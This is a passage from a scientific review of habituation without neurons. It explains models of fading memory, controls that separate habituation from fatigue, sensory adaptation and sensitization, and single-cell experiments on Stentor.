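Smart and colleagues build their model in three steps. They first write the response as the input $u$ multiplied by a receptivity between 0 and 1. If receptivity simply decayed with time after the first pulse, the response would shrink as required, but it would go on shrinking after the pulses stopped. Receptivity therefore has to depend on recent input, so the second step adds a memory $x$ that input raises and time lowers:

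$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta u - \alpha x .$$

Here $\beta$ sets how much a given input adds to the memory and $\alpha$ sets how fast the memory drains. In the third step, a fuller memory reduces the response:

$$y = \frac{u}{1+x^N}, \qquad N \ge 1 .$$

When there has been little recent input, $x$ is close to zero and the system passes the input on in full. After many pulses, $x$ is large and the response is small. Once the pulses stop, $x$ decays and the response recovers. The equation for the memory is linear, and all the nonlinearity is in the last step. The exact formula for that step matters little, provided it lets input through when $x$ is low and blocks it when $x$ is high.

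Solving the memory equation gives

$$x(t) = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{t} e^{-\alpha (t-\tau)}\, u(\tau)\, d\tau ,$$

so each past input counts for less the older it is. A system has fading memory if its present output depends less and less on inputs the further back they lie. In this model, fading memory is what produces spontaneous recovery. (Attention in a transformer, as Smart and colleagues point out, has no such decay with distance.)

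The arithmetic is easy in discrete time. Suppose each pulse has strength 1 and adds 1 to the memory, which halves between pulses. The response to a pulse is $1/(1+x)$, where $x$ is the memory just before the pulse.

| Pulse | Memory just before the pulse | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Fourth | 0.875 | 0.53 |
| After many pulses | 1 | 0.50 |
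| Next pulse after three omissions | 0.125 | 0.89 |

The memory levels off because each pulse eventually adds as much as decays before the next. It is then 2 just after a pulse and 1 just before the following one. If the experimenter skips three pulses, the memory falls to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at the times of the skipped pulses and to 0.125 by the time the next pulse arrives. The parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $N$ stay fixed throughout, so the model habituates through a change in its state.

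This simple model can describe real animals fairly well. Smart and colleagues report that Boon and colleagues added randomness to it and fitted it to data from more than a hundred fruit flies. The data recorded whether each fly jumped on each of 1,050 occasions when the light went off. With three parameters per fly, the model captured much of the pattern. But as Smart and colleagues warn, a good fit does not show that $x$ corresponds to any particular molecule in the fly.

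Their claim that the model also shows potentiation of habituation is more doubtful. In an example from their earlier paper, *Minimal motifs for habituating systems* (2024), the model received five pulses, rested for ten periods and then received five more. With their settings, about a third of the memory remained when the second series began. The responses in that series were weaker, which is all their formal criterion for potentiation requires. But in Gershman's description of potentiation in animals, the response recovers to roughly its original level, given enough time, and then declines faster in the second series.

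A model with one memory variable can't do that. If its response has returned to the original level, then $x$ has returned to zero, and the second series must repeat the first exactly. Some other change has to persist without showing in the response. A slower variable could store it and change how the faster one is formed or read out. This is called second-order memory.

### Frequency, intensity and the other hallmarks

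A model with one memory variable also reproduces only half of frequency sensitivity. Suppose the pulses in the worked example come twice as often, so that the memory keeps about 71% of its value between them instead of half. The memory then levels off at 2.41 just before each pulse, and the response falls to 0.29 instead of 0.50. The decline is deeper, as it should be with more frequent stimulation, but recovery is slower when it should be faster. When the pulses stop, the memory decays from 3.41 instead of 2, so the response takes about 4.8 of the original intervals to return to 0.89 instead of 4.

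John Staddon found the remedy in the 1990s, which is to connect two units in series so that the output of the first becomes the input of the second. In Smart and colleagues' version,

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \beta_1 u - \alpha_1 x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \beta_2 y_1 - \alpha_2 x_2, \qquad y_1 = g(x_1,u), \qquad y = g(x_2,y_1),$$

where $g$ is the same kind of nonlinear step as before and the second memory drains much more slowly than the first. Frequent pulses keep the first memory full, so the first unit passes little on and the slow memory gains little. When pulses are rarer, the first memory has time to drain between them, more gets through, and the slow memory fills further. After the last pulse the fast memory soon empties, and the slow one determines how long the rest of the recovery takes. Smart and colleagues ran this with a slow memory that drained ten times more slowly than the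 fast one, and again with one that drained fifty times more slowly. Both times, the response recovered sooner after frequent pulses.

Intensity needs a different addition. In the worked example, a pulse of strength 2 adds 2 to the memory. The response starts at 2 and settles at 0.67, a third of its starting value, whereas the response to a pulse of strength 1 settles at half. The stronger stimulus produces more habituation, which is the wrong way round. Smart and colleagues correct this with an input gate, a function that transforms the stimulus before it reaches the memory:

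$$h(u) = \frac{2u}{1+u^N} .$$

With $N=2$, a stimulus of strength 1 enters the memory as 1, but a stimulus of strength 3 enters as only 0.6. The strong stimulus leaves a smaller trace, so the response to it habituates less. The output also needs rescaling so that a strong stimulus doesn't get a larger response just because it is strong. The gate works only over a limited range, because below strength 1 a weaker stimulus leaves a smaller trace. Smart and colleagues chose the gate because it yields the hallmark. They suggest that enzymes could implement it, but they do not identify such a gate in any organism.

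Some of the other hallmarks require smaller changes to the model. If the response is $u-x$, or zero whenever $x$ is larger than $u$, the memory $x$ can keep growing after the response reaches zero. Recovery then takes longer, which is subliminal accumulation. A second stimulus that reduces $x$ produces dishabituation, and separate units for separate stimuli produce specificity. Smart and colleagues don't try to model long-term habituation or the habituation of dishabituation.

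### Models built from biochemistry

The variable $x$ could be a voltage or the amount of a substance. Eckert and colleagues asked whether reactions common in cells could produce the hallmarks. In their models, enzymes switch proteins between an active and an inactive form, for instance by attaching and removing a phosphate group. The network that behaved most cleanly uses an incoherent feedforward motif, in which the stimulus activates both a response protein and a memory protein that switches the response protein off.

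A single motif of this kind habituated and recovered, but Eckert and colleagues never found settings that made it sensitive to frequency. Following Staddon, they connected two in series. They searched for values of the resulting model's 14 parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far. The best set gave the results below. Time and strength are in arbitrary units. The response counts as level when two successive peaks differ by less than 1%, and as recovered when it comes within 5% of the first peak.

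| Strength of stimulus | Time between stimuli | Stimuli until the response is level | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 14 | 1549 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 | 1914 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 2063 |
| 20 | 15 | 32 | 2291 |
| 30 | 15 | 40 | 2600 |

The first three rows show both halves of frequency sensitivity. When stimuli are more frequent, the response levels off after fewer stimuli and recovers sooner. The rows for strengths 10, 20 and 30 at the same interval show intensity sensitivity. The mechanism resembles that of Smart and colleagues' paired units. The second memory protein loses its activity more than twenty times more slowly than the first, and more frequent stimulation raises the first memory while lowering the second. Eckert and colleagues call this opposite movement "reversal". They also found it in three other networks and in Staddon's own model when they reanalysed it.

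All four of their networks show the seven hallmarks that involve only one stimulus. The seven are not independent, which makes this result less impressive. The search selected for frequency and intensity sensitivity, and three more hallmarks followed from the slow memory alone. When a second series began halfway through recovery, some of that memory remained and the response levelled off after 10 stimuli instead of 14, which Eckert and colleagues count as potentiation. When stimulation continued after the response had levelled off, the slow memory kept building up and recovery took 1902 units instead of 1549, which is subliminal accumulation. They count long-term habituation as present for the same reason as potentiation, but acknowledge that their models offer little insight into memories that last for days. If an organism passes five tests, that may therefore be evidence of only one or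 two underlying properties.

The models show only what a cell could do with ordinary chemistry. Perhaps the closest evidence from real cells comes from experiments that Dan Koshland began publishing in 1990 on PC12 cells, a line derived from a rat tumour. With repeated stimulation, the cells released less and less noradrenaline. Koshland's group found intensity sensitivity and a stronger decline with more frequent stimuli, but according to Eckert and colleagues, they did not test how fast the response recovered after stimulation at different frequencies. In the models, that measurement distinguishes a system with two memories from a system with one.

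### Habituation as inference

Gershman approaches habituation from the opposite end. He asks what an organism ought to do if it can't tell directly whether a disturbance is dangerous, and derives habituation from the answer. In his model, the organism receives noisy signals from a hidden state of the world, such as how violent the disturbances around it currently are. It estimates that state by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Its response equals the probability that the state lies above a danger threshold $\psi$:

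$$y_t = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_t - \psi}{s_t}\right),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the organism's best estimate, $s_t$ is its uncertainty about that estimate, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose that the threshold is 1, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty $s_t$ is 1. The probability of danger is then 0.31. Repeated signals make the organism more certain, and as $s_t$ falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25, the probability drops to 0.16 and then 0.02, even though the estimate stays the same. The organism stops responding because it has become sure that the disturbance is mild. When the signals stop, old evidence gradually becomes less relevant, uncertainty grows again and the response recovers.

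If the estimate is 1.5 instead, the same gain in certainty raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.98. A strong stimulus therefore produces sensitization, and does so faster when it comes more often. Gershman notes that Groves and Thompson had observed this in experiments. The model also explains why potentiation can occur after the response has fully recovered, because the uncertainty is still lower than at the start and new signals therefore change the response more quickly. It also predicts that dishabituation should be stronger where habituation is more specific to its stimulus, which experimenters could test.

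These results depend on how quickly the organism assumes its surroundings change. If it assumes they change almost completely from moment to moment, old signals are useless and the model doesn't habituate. If it assumes they hardly change, the model habituates but loses its sensitivity to frequency. Gershman has to choose an assumption that suits the timing of the experiment. His derivation gives a reason why habituation is useful, but it doesn't show that a cell calculates probabilities. The formulas for $\mu_t$ and $s_t$ use the complete record of past signals, which is surely more than a Stentor stores.

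*Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* measures the benefit of habituation by how much information a system's activity carries about the signal. In its model, a slow store suppresses the response, and the information rises steeply at an intermediate level of habituation, where the system best balances information against energy use. The model also reproduced the main features of neural activity recorded in a zebrafish larva during repeated exposure to looming shapes.

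Gershman's model and the biochemical ones are relevant to a dispute over what the declining response measures. In 2023 Colwill and colleagues argued that the hallmarks fail to separate learning from performance, a distinction Tolman's rats illustrate. They recommend habituating groups of animals on different schedules, waiting, and then giving every group the same test. Davis did this in 1970 with the startle response in rats. Rats trained with infrequent stimuli responded less at the later test than those trained with frequent ones, even though frequent stimuli usually produce weaker responses during training.

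Both models reproduce this pattern. In Eckert and colleagues' version, frequent stimulation leaves less of the slow memory behind, so the response both levels off and recovers sooner. They conclude that both sides of the dispute are correct, which is true of the behaviour but doesn't settle which measurement shows how much an organism has learned. If learning is what the organism retains, the later test is the better measure, and a steep decline during training is a poor guide.

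## How learning is told apart from fatigue, sensory adaptation and sensitization

A response can decline for reasons other than habituation. The organism may have lost the capacity to respond, or its receptors may no longer detect the stimulus. *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008; printed 2009), the source of the list of ten hallmarks, therefore limits its definition of habituation to declines that don't involve sensory adaptation, sensory fatigue or motor fatigue. Growing responses can also be misread, because sensitization can look like dishabituation or conditioning. Experimenters have a control for each of these alternative explanations, but several of the controls rule out less than they seem to.

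### Fatigue

Fatigue is a loss of the capacity to produce a response, whatever the stimulus. If an organism stops responding to one stimulus but still responds in the same way to another, that is evidence against fatigue. *Hydra*, for example, stopped contracting when prodded but still contracted in response to light. Recovery after rest is not evidence against fatigue, because a tired muscle also recovers, although Bonzanni and colleagues treat reversibility as what distinguishes habituation from fatigue.

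The second stimulus has to match the first in strength. A partly fatigued muscle may fail to respond to a light tap but still respond to a violent one, so a response to a stronger stimulus doesn't rule out partial fatigue. The encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* gives the example of a cat that has stopped turning its head towards a bell. The experimenter should then try another stimulus that normally produces a turn of the same size.

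Researchers can also test for fatigue by checking other behaviour that uses the same muscles and neurons. *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, crawls backwards when someone taps the side of its dish, and does so less as the taps are repeated. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* (Bozorgmehr, Ardiel and colleagues, 2013) describes how Wicks and Rankin habituated worms to taps and then measured spontaneous backward crawling and backward crawling provoked by heat. Neither had changed. The muscles and the neurons that command backward movement were therefore still working normally, and the change had to be in the touch-sensing neurons or in their connections to the command neurons. This rules out fatigue but not a loss of sensitivity in the touch-sensing neurons.

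### Sensory adaptation and the bacterium

Sensory adaptation is a loss of sensitivity in the receptor or early signalling pathway under continued stimulation. The standard example comes from chemotaxis, the way bacteria such as *E. coli* steer towards food. The cell swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random direction. When its receptors detect a rising concentration of an attractant, they reduce the activity of an enzyme that triggers tumbling, so the cell keeps going the same way. If the concentration then stays at the new level, the cell attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which restores the enzyme's activity and returns tumbling to its old rate.

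A simple model has the enzyme's activity $a$ rise with methylation $m$ and fall with the attractant signal $L$:

$$a = G(m - L), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = k\,(a_0 - a),$$

where $G$ is an increasing function and $k$ sets the speed of adjustment. While activity is below $a_0$, methylation increases and pushes it back up. The adjustment stops only when $a = a_0$. Since $L$ doesn't appear in that condition, the cell returns to the same rate of tumbling at any constant concentration within its range. This keeps it sensitive to the next change, which is what it needs to follow a gradient.

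*E. coli* also shows why stimulus specificity is a poor control for sensory adaptation, because adaptation can itself be specific to one stimulus. A cell that has adapted to the amino acid serine still responds to another, aspartate. The two bind to different receptors, and methylation mostly adjusts the receptors that are detecting a stimulus.

In *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, pupae contracted their abdomens less and less as a light stimulus was repeated, then contracted more when the experimenters switched to vibration. The stronger response shows that the abdomen could still contract, but it doesn't rule out sensory adaptation, because light and vibration act on different receptors and only those for light may have adapted. This weakens the paper's conclusion that sensory adaptation can hardly explain the decline.

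A second stimulus in the same sense is a better test for ruling out sensory adaptation than one in a different sense. In *The mechanism of dishabituation*, Steiner and Barry (2014) played 24 students ten tones of one pitch, then one tone of another pitch with the same loudness and duration. The two pitches were 1,000 and 1,500 hertz, and the tones came 13 to 15 seconds apart. The response measured was a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance, which reflects sweating. It shrank over the ten tones and grew again when the pitch changed. But tones of different pitch excite partly different cells in the inner ear, so adaptation of those cells might explain some of the recovery.

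Abramson and Chicas-Mosier recommend dealing with adaptation through timing instead. The experimenter spaces the stimuli far enough apart for adaptation to wear off, or tests the organism some time after training. This requires knowing how long adaptation lasts in that organism. Habituation also fades, so too long an interval may remove the effect under study. In an animal, the more direct check is to record from the first central synapse that receives the signal, as *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* describes for the auditory system. If a cat has stopped turning its head toward a sound but the signal still reaches that synapse undiminished, adaptation in the ear did not cause the change.

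The speed of recovery provides another test. If stimulation simply wears down a receptor or a muscle, more frequent stimulation should wear it down further and delay recovery. Hallmark 4 requires the opposite, so faster recovery after frequent stimulation is evidence against fatigue alone or adaptation alone, but the two together can still produce it. In Staddon's two-unit model, the first unit could be a receptor that adapts and recovers quickly, and the second a muscle that tires and recovers slowly. Frequent taps quickly dull the receptor, so few signals reach the muscle and it tires less. The model's equations are unchanged, so recovery is still faster after frequent taps, even though the organism has only adaptation and fatigue.

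### Constant input and repeated pulses

"Adaptation" also has a mathematical sense in systems biology, where a system adapts perfectly if its response to any constant input eventually returns to the same level, as the bacterium's tumbling does. This definition concerns only the response, not the receptors. Smart and colleagues show that a system can have this property without habituating to repeated pulses, and vice versa.

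The weight on a spring, with velocity as the output, can adapt without habituating. Under a constant push the weight moves to a new position and stops, so its velocity returns to zero however hard the push and whatever the amount of damping. With heavy damping, repeated pushes produce smaller and smaller peaks, as the last section explained. With light damping the weight keeps swinging, and a push that catches it already moving outwards can produce a higher peak than the one before. Smart and colleagues found adaptation without habituation in a chemical feedback circuit too, where the output, unlike velocity, never falls below zero. Two of the circuit's substances neutralise each other, and raising the rate of this reaction from 0.5 to 16 abolished habituation, while the circuit still adapted perfectly.

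The minimal model of habituation fails in the other direction. Its response is $u/(1+x)$ in the simplest case, and under constant input the memory $x$ settles at $\beta u/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, a constant input of 1 ends in a response of 0.5, and a constant input of 2 ends in a response of 0.67. The final level depends on the input, so the model does not adapt perfectly, yet it habituates to pulses and recovers. (Many biologists also use "adaptation" for any substantial drop in response, complete or not. Smart and colleagues accept that habituation generally implies adaptation in that looser sense.)

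An experiment with one sustained stimulus can't replace one with repeated pulses. *Neurophysiological measurements of planarian brain activity* reports both kinds of experiment in flatworms. During a five-second vibration, the brain's response began to fall after the first second. In another test, half-second vibrations came every 30 seconds, about 40 times in the first session, and the response fell from one vibration to the next. Each half-second vibration ended before the drop seen during the long vibration would have begun, so the decline over repetitions is unlikely to be the same effect.

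### Dishabituation and the dual-process theory

In the same flatworms, one second of aversive ultraviolet light restored the response to vibration, though the light gave the muscles no rest. Many researchers regard this kind of result as the best evidence for habituation. Bozorgmehr and colleagues reason that only time can restore a fatigued or adapted response, whereas a novel or noxious stimulus can restore a habituated one at once.

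Strong stimuli also sensitize, which weakens this evidence. Five seconds of the same ultraviolet light left the flatworms' brain activity at one and a half to two times its starting level for tens of seconds. An animal in that state might respond more to anything, including a vibration that its receptors now detect poorly. The light may therefore have made the flatworms more excitable without reversing the original decline.

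Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, built a general theory on this possibility. Their dual-process theory holds that repeated stimulation sets off two independent processes, one that lowers the response and one that raises it. *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* explains where each belongs. Habituation occurs in the pathway from the particular stimulus to the response, and sensitization comes from a "state" system that affects responses in general. Sensitization, when it occurs, dominates early, so a response may rise before it falls. In the simplest form,

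$$R = R_0 - H + S,$$

where $R_0$ is the initial response, $H$ is the amount that habituation has removed and $S$ is the amount that sensitization adds.

Suppose the response starts at 10 and habituation ($H$) lowers it by 6, to 4. A loud noise follows, and the next response is 8. The noise may have cancelled most of the habituation, reducing $H$ from 6 to 2. On the dual-process theory, it instead raised sensitization ($S$) from 0 to 4 and left $H$ unchanged. One measurement isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a second one after a wait might be. Sensitization fades, so if the dual-process theory is right, the response should drop back towards 4 even if the original stimulus isn't presented during the wait. Habituation also wears off during that time, so the experimenter needs a comparison group that rests for just as long without having heard the noise.

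A further control is to give the strong stimulus to animals that have not been habituated. If their responses grow as much, general sensitization is enough to explain dishabituation. In the sea snail *Aplysia*, however, Rankin and Carew (1988), in *Dishabituation and sensitization emerge as separate processes during development in Aplysia*, found that the two appear at different stages of development, whereas they should appear together if dishabituation were only sensitization. Hawkins, Cohen and Kandel (2006), in *Dishabituation in Aplysia can involve either reversal of habituation or superimposed sensitization*, concluded that both mechanisms exist in the species.

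Steiner and Barry tested the theory in 24 students. After the odd tone, the students responded more strongly to the original tone, and their general arousal, measured by baseline skin conductance, also rose. If the theory is right, students whose arousal rose more should also have shown more dishabituation, but the correlations were not significant (0.21 when the students had no task and 0.17 when they counted the tones). Steiner and Barry conclude that the odd tone disrupts habituation itself. That conclusion is too firm for such a small group, in which a measured correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true one of nearly 0.6. The odd tone also replaced an ordinary one, which doubled the gap before the original tone returned, so some of the "dishabituation" could be spontaneous recovery. A silent gap of equal length would have been a useful control.

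A failure to dishabituate is also hard to interpret. Stahlman (2011) habituated crabs to a visual predator and then played a noise. Ten seconds at 89 decibels produced no significant dishabituation, but 50 seconds at 95 decibels restored the withdrawal response. An experimenter who had tried only the weaker noise might have attributed the weakened response to fatigue. Stahlman proposes that the noise both distracts and sensitizes the crabs, and that the two effects interact.

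In *Auditory Stimulation Dishabituates Olfactory Responses via Noradrenergic Cortical Modulation*, a sound restored animals' response to an odour to which they had habituated. Unlike the light test on *Hydra*, this meets the strict definition of dishabituation. Blocking one type of noradrenaline receptor in the brain's olfactory cortex disrupted the recovery. The recovery therefore depends on the brain, which makes adaptation in the nose an unlikely cause of the original decline.

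Some animals also habituate to a stimulus in one place and respond to it again in another, as Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) report in *Context-Specific Habituation*. This is good evidence against fatigue, since a tired muscle should be tired wherever the animal is, provided that moving the animal does not itself sensitize it. It also suggests that habituation sometimes involves an association between the stimulus and its surroundings, which needs its own controls.

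### Pseudo-conditioning and contingency

Conditioning experiments such as the one on *Paramecium* pair a cue (the tone) with an outcome that already produces a response (the shock). If exposure to the outcome alone makes the organism respond to the cue, the result is pseudo-conditioning. Pseudo-conditioning is a greater risk when the cue already produces a weak version of the response, as a light touch does in *Mimosa*. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier call training with such a cue alpha conditioning and insist that it also needs proper control groups.

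The usual control is an unpaired group, which gets as many tones and shocks as the paired group, but with the tones well separated in time from the shocks. If the unpaired group responds to the tone just as much, the pairing made no difference. When each organism has to serve as its own control, the experimenter can present two cues and follow only one with the outcome. A stronger response to that cue suggests conditioning, provided that the experimenter swaps the cues' roles in half of the organisms, since one cue may be more noticeable.

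Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, starts from the idea that true conditioning depends on the contingency between cue and outcome. Contingency is the difference that the cue makes to the probability of the outcome:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no cue}).$$

To compute it, divide a session into 100 equal intervals and sound the tone in 20 of them.

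| Schedule | Shocks in the 20 intervals with the tone | Shocks in the 80 without it | $\Delta P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 16 | 4 | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| Random | 4 | 16 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
| Unpaired | 0 | 20 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Few shocks, all with the tone | 4 | 0 | 0.20 − 0 = 0.20 |

The unpaired schedule has a negative contingency, so the tone signals a period free of shock, and an animal may learn that. A difference between the paired and unpaired groups could then come partly from learning in the control group. Rescorla's remedy is the truly random control, in which the cue and the outcome occur independently in time, making the contingency zero (Rescorla, 1983, *This Week's Citation Classic*).

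The random schedule and the one with few shocks both contain four pairings, so the number of pairings cannot explain a difference in how frightening the tone becomes. In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* (1968), Rescorla compared two such schedules, measuring fear by how much the tone suppressed an animal's ongoing behaviour. Shocks that came only during the tone produced substantial conditioning, but there was none when shocks were just as likely without the tone. A second experiment, with four probabilities of shock, also found no conditioning when shocks were equally likely with and without the tone. Otherwise, fear increased with the probability of shock during the tone and decreased with the probability of shock without it.

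But animals can still learn from a schedule designed to have zero contingency. *Pavlovian Conditioning and the Random Control Procedure* (Kremer, 1968) reports pilot work in which the truly random schedule made the tone suppress behaviour. Chance may be part of the reason. If six of the 20 shocks in the example happen to coincide with the tone, that session has a contingency of about 0.13, and an animal that meets several coincidences early on cannot know that they will even out. Learning in a random group makes real conditioning look smaller, while learning in an unpaired group can make it look larger, so an experiment with both controls is more convincing than one with only one of them.

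### Can adaptation be excluded in a single cell?

The rule that sensory adaptation does not count as learning came from animals in which receptors, nervous system and muscles are separate. *Habituation to pain* follows this rule and reserves "habituation" for changes in the spinal cord and brain, though it notes that some scholars also recognise a "peripheral" habituation in the sensory nerves. In a single cell, which has no spinal cord or brain, the channels that detect a touch, the chemistry that stores its effect and the fibres that contract may be a few micrometres apart and share the same molecules.

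The location of the change is an unreliable criterion even in animals. Part of the worm's habituation to taps occurs in its touch neurons, where the calcium response to touch shrinks with repetition. Dopamine slows this shrinkage in some of these neurons, but only when food is present, which would be unexpected if the receptors were simply worn out. Bozorgmehr and colleagues also describe a mutant that geneticists had isolated because it failed to adapt to chemicals, and that also kept responding to taps. Adaptation and habituation may therefore share a mechanism. Anyone who rejects habituation in Stentor because the change is in its receptors should also reject part of it in the worm.

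Sensitization is less of a problem. Groves and Thompson's theory places it in a separate system of neurons, which a single cell lacks, but *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* points out that habituation and sensitization can both occur at one synapse in the frog's spinal cord. The two processes therefore don't need separate neurons, and an experimenter can look for both in a single cell with the same behavioural tests.

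Excluding fatigue remains principled in a single cell, because experimenters can test whether the cell can still contract. Excluding sensory adaptation is principled only if it is distinguished from habituation by what the change does. One possible test compares two responses that depend on the same receptor. A loss of receptor sensitivity should weaken both, whereas habituation may weaken only one. Few cells have a convenient second response, however. Without one, it is reasonable to judge the cell by specificity within one sense, dishabituation and the timing of recovery, and to accept that the change might be in the receptor. This makes the boundary less sharp, because if bacterial receptors passed the same tests with repeated pulses, their adaptation would also have to count as habituation.

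### From observed pattern to conclusion

| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The response declines with repetition | The response has declined | Habituation, fatigue, adaptation |
| It also recovers after rest | The decline is reversible | Habituation, fatigue, adaptation |
| An equally strong stimulus in another sense still works | Fatigue is not the cause | Habituation, adaptation |
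| An equally strong stimulus in the same sense still works | Fatigue and a general loss of sensitivity in that sense are not the cause | Habituation, adaptation of particular receptors |
| Recovery is faster after more frequent stimulation | Neither simple fatigue nor simple adaptation is the cause | Habituation, fast adaptation combined with slow fatigue |
| The original response returns after a strong, different stimulus | Something other than rest may have restored it | Dishabituation, sensitization, recovery during the gap |
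| It returns further than after an equal rest, and the strong stimulus has no such effect on unhabituated organisms | Habituation, with dishabituation | Where in the organism the change occurred |
| The response to a cue grows equally in paired and control groups | No evidence of conditioning | Sensitization, pseudo-conditioning, learning in the control group |
| It grows more in the paired group than in the unpaired group only | The timing of cue and outcome matters | Conditioning, or learning in the unpaired group that the cue means safety |
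| It grows more in the paired group than in both the unpaired and the truly random groups | Classical conditioning | What the organism has associated with what |

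## Habituation in Stentor, slime moulds and Mimosa

Much of the evidence for habituation without neurons comes from Stentor, the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* and *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched or jolted. In all three, the response declines with repeated stimulation. The experiments differ in how well they rule out fatigue and sensory adaptation, and in how many other hallmarks of habituation they test for.

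### Stentor: where the change occurs

Later work on Stentor builds on experiments that David Wood published in 1969. He gave cells a long series of identical taps and recorded which contracted each time. According to Rajan and colleagues' summary, the proportion contracting fell over the series, and it fell faster when the taps were weak. Habituated cells still contracted in response to a strong tap, and repeated strong taps prevented habituation.

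Rajan and colleagues treat the response to strong taps as evidence against exhaustion, but on its own this is weak because the second stimulus was stronger than the first. Wood's later electrical recordings are better evidence. A tap opens channels in the cell's membrane and changes the voltage across it. This change, the receptor potential, triggers an action potential, an electrical pulse that lets calcium into the cell, and the calcium makes the fibres contract. As a cell habituated, its receptor potential shrank but its action potential hardly changed. The change was therefore in the step that detects the tap, and the later steps were still working.

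That makes fatigue unlikely, but it puts the change where sensory adaptation would occur. Wood found that stimulating one region of the cell's surface habituated the whole cell. This counts against the simplest kind of adaptation, because channels elsewhere on the surface can't have worn out through their own use.

Wood also concluded that habituation depends on how many taps a cell receives, and in what pattern, and not on how often it contracts. Recent data agree. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026), a Harvard preprint that the journal eLife published with its reviews, found that cells more likely to contract at the start did not habituate sooner. The correlation was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.22. If contracting tired the cells, the readiest ones should have stopped first. (Wood gave a 1988 paper the title *Habituation in Stentor: a response-dependent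 process*, so his own view may have been less simple.)

### Abrupt switches in single cells

The contraction rate of a group of cells can decline smoothly even if no single cell's does. In 2023 Rajan and colleagues filmed individual cells under an automated tapping device and looked for the point where each cell's contraction rate changed most. Of 22 cells, 20 showed a significant change, and none showed a second one. When the researchers shuffled the order of each cell's responses, the changes were much less significant.

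In tests on simulated cells, this method sometimes found steps in gradual data too. The timing of the steps is more informative. If a responsive cell has the same chance of switching at every tap, the number of taps before it switches should follow a geometric distribution, in which the number of cells switching falls by a constant factor from each tap to the next. The 18 cells in this analysis fitted that distribution well and the gradual alternative badly. In another 44 cells, which received weaker taps, the abrupt model still fitted better, but the data didn't exclude the gradual one.

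These results led to the two-state model. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities of contracting in the responsive and unresponsive states, and $p_{12}$ and $p_{21}$ the probabilities of switching out of the responsive state and back, the proportion of cells contracting settles at

$$P_s = \frac{P_2\,p_{12} + P_1\,p_{21}}{p_{12}+p_{21}}, \qquad \text{with a decay time of } \tau = \frac{1}{p_{12}+p_{21}} \text{ taps}.$$

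For example, if $P_1 = 0.8$, $P_2 = 0.1$, $p_{12} = 0.09$ and $p_{21} = 0.01$, about 80% of the cells contract at first. The proportion then falls smoothly to 17%, even though each cell changes abruptly. Most of the drop happens in the first 10 taps or so.

### The chemistry of the switch

*Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Albright and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stentor habituated faster and stayed habituated for longer when either of two drugs impaired its production of new proteins. Such drugs impair learning in animals. The researchers infer that Stentor learns by modifying proteins it already has, and needs new protein to forget. Wallace Marshall, the senior author, told UCSF that he and others had long assumed that forming a memory meant making a molecule and forgetting meant losing it.

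A cell weakened by a poison might also show a faster decline and a slower recovery. The inference therefore depends on whether treated cells contract normally in response to the first taps and to harder ones. But general weakness would not explain why other drugs had the opposite effect and impaired habituation. These drugs block kinases and phosphatases, the enzymes that attach and remove phosphate groups. One of them, KN-93, reduced both the speed and the extent of habituation. KN-93 inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that animal neurons also use to adjust their sensitivity, but it also blocks some calcium channels, so it is unclear from this result which of the two matters.

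The cells' descendants also kept the memory after division. This fits the study's proposal that the change is spread across many surface receptors better than it fits a change at one place in the cell.

### Faster relearning

Wood found that if habituated cells rested until they contracted as often as they had before habituation, they habituated faster in a second series of taps. A single memory variable can't produce this effect, called potentiation, after full recovery. But recovery is often incomplete, and what remains of the first memory may then make habituation in the second series look faster than it is.

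*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports an experiment that the Harvard group designed to separate these possibilities. An electromagnet tapped the dish from below 60 times, then tapped it another 60 times after the cells had rested. The taps came 1, 2 or 3 minutes apart, and the rest lasted 1, 2, 3 or 5 hours, giving 12 conditions. With 100 cells in each condition and 120 taps per cell, the researchers recorded 144,000 responses, each as a contraction or no contraction. They counted only cells that stayed anchored throughout.

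They then estimated how each cell's probability of contracting changed, using a Hill curve, which in its standard form is

$$y(s) = a + \frac{i-a}{1+(s/K)^n}.$$

Here $s$ is the tap number, $i$ is the initial probability and $a$ is the final one. The probability has fallen halfway from $i$ to $a$ after $K$ taps, and a larger $n$ makes the fall more abrupt. With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest, the typical $n$ in the first series was 11.6, which supports the earlier finding of abrupt switches.

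The spread of switching times fits that finding less well. The median cell was halfway down after 11 taps, and 95% of cells reached that point between taps 3 and 27. If every cell had the same constant chance of switching and the median were 11, about 12% would switch within the first two taps, and a few would take nearly 60. The real cells varied less. The statistical method pulls the estimates for different cells towards each other, which may account for part of the difference.

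In the second series, the cells' response fell halfway after 36% fewer taps. But it also started at only about 70% of its original level, so incomplete recovery could still explain the faster decline.

### The argument for a second-order memory

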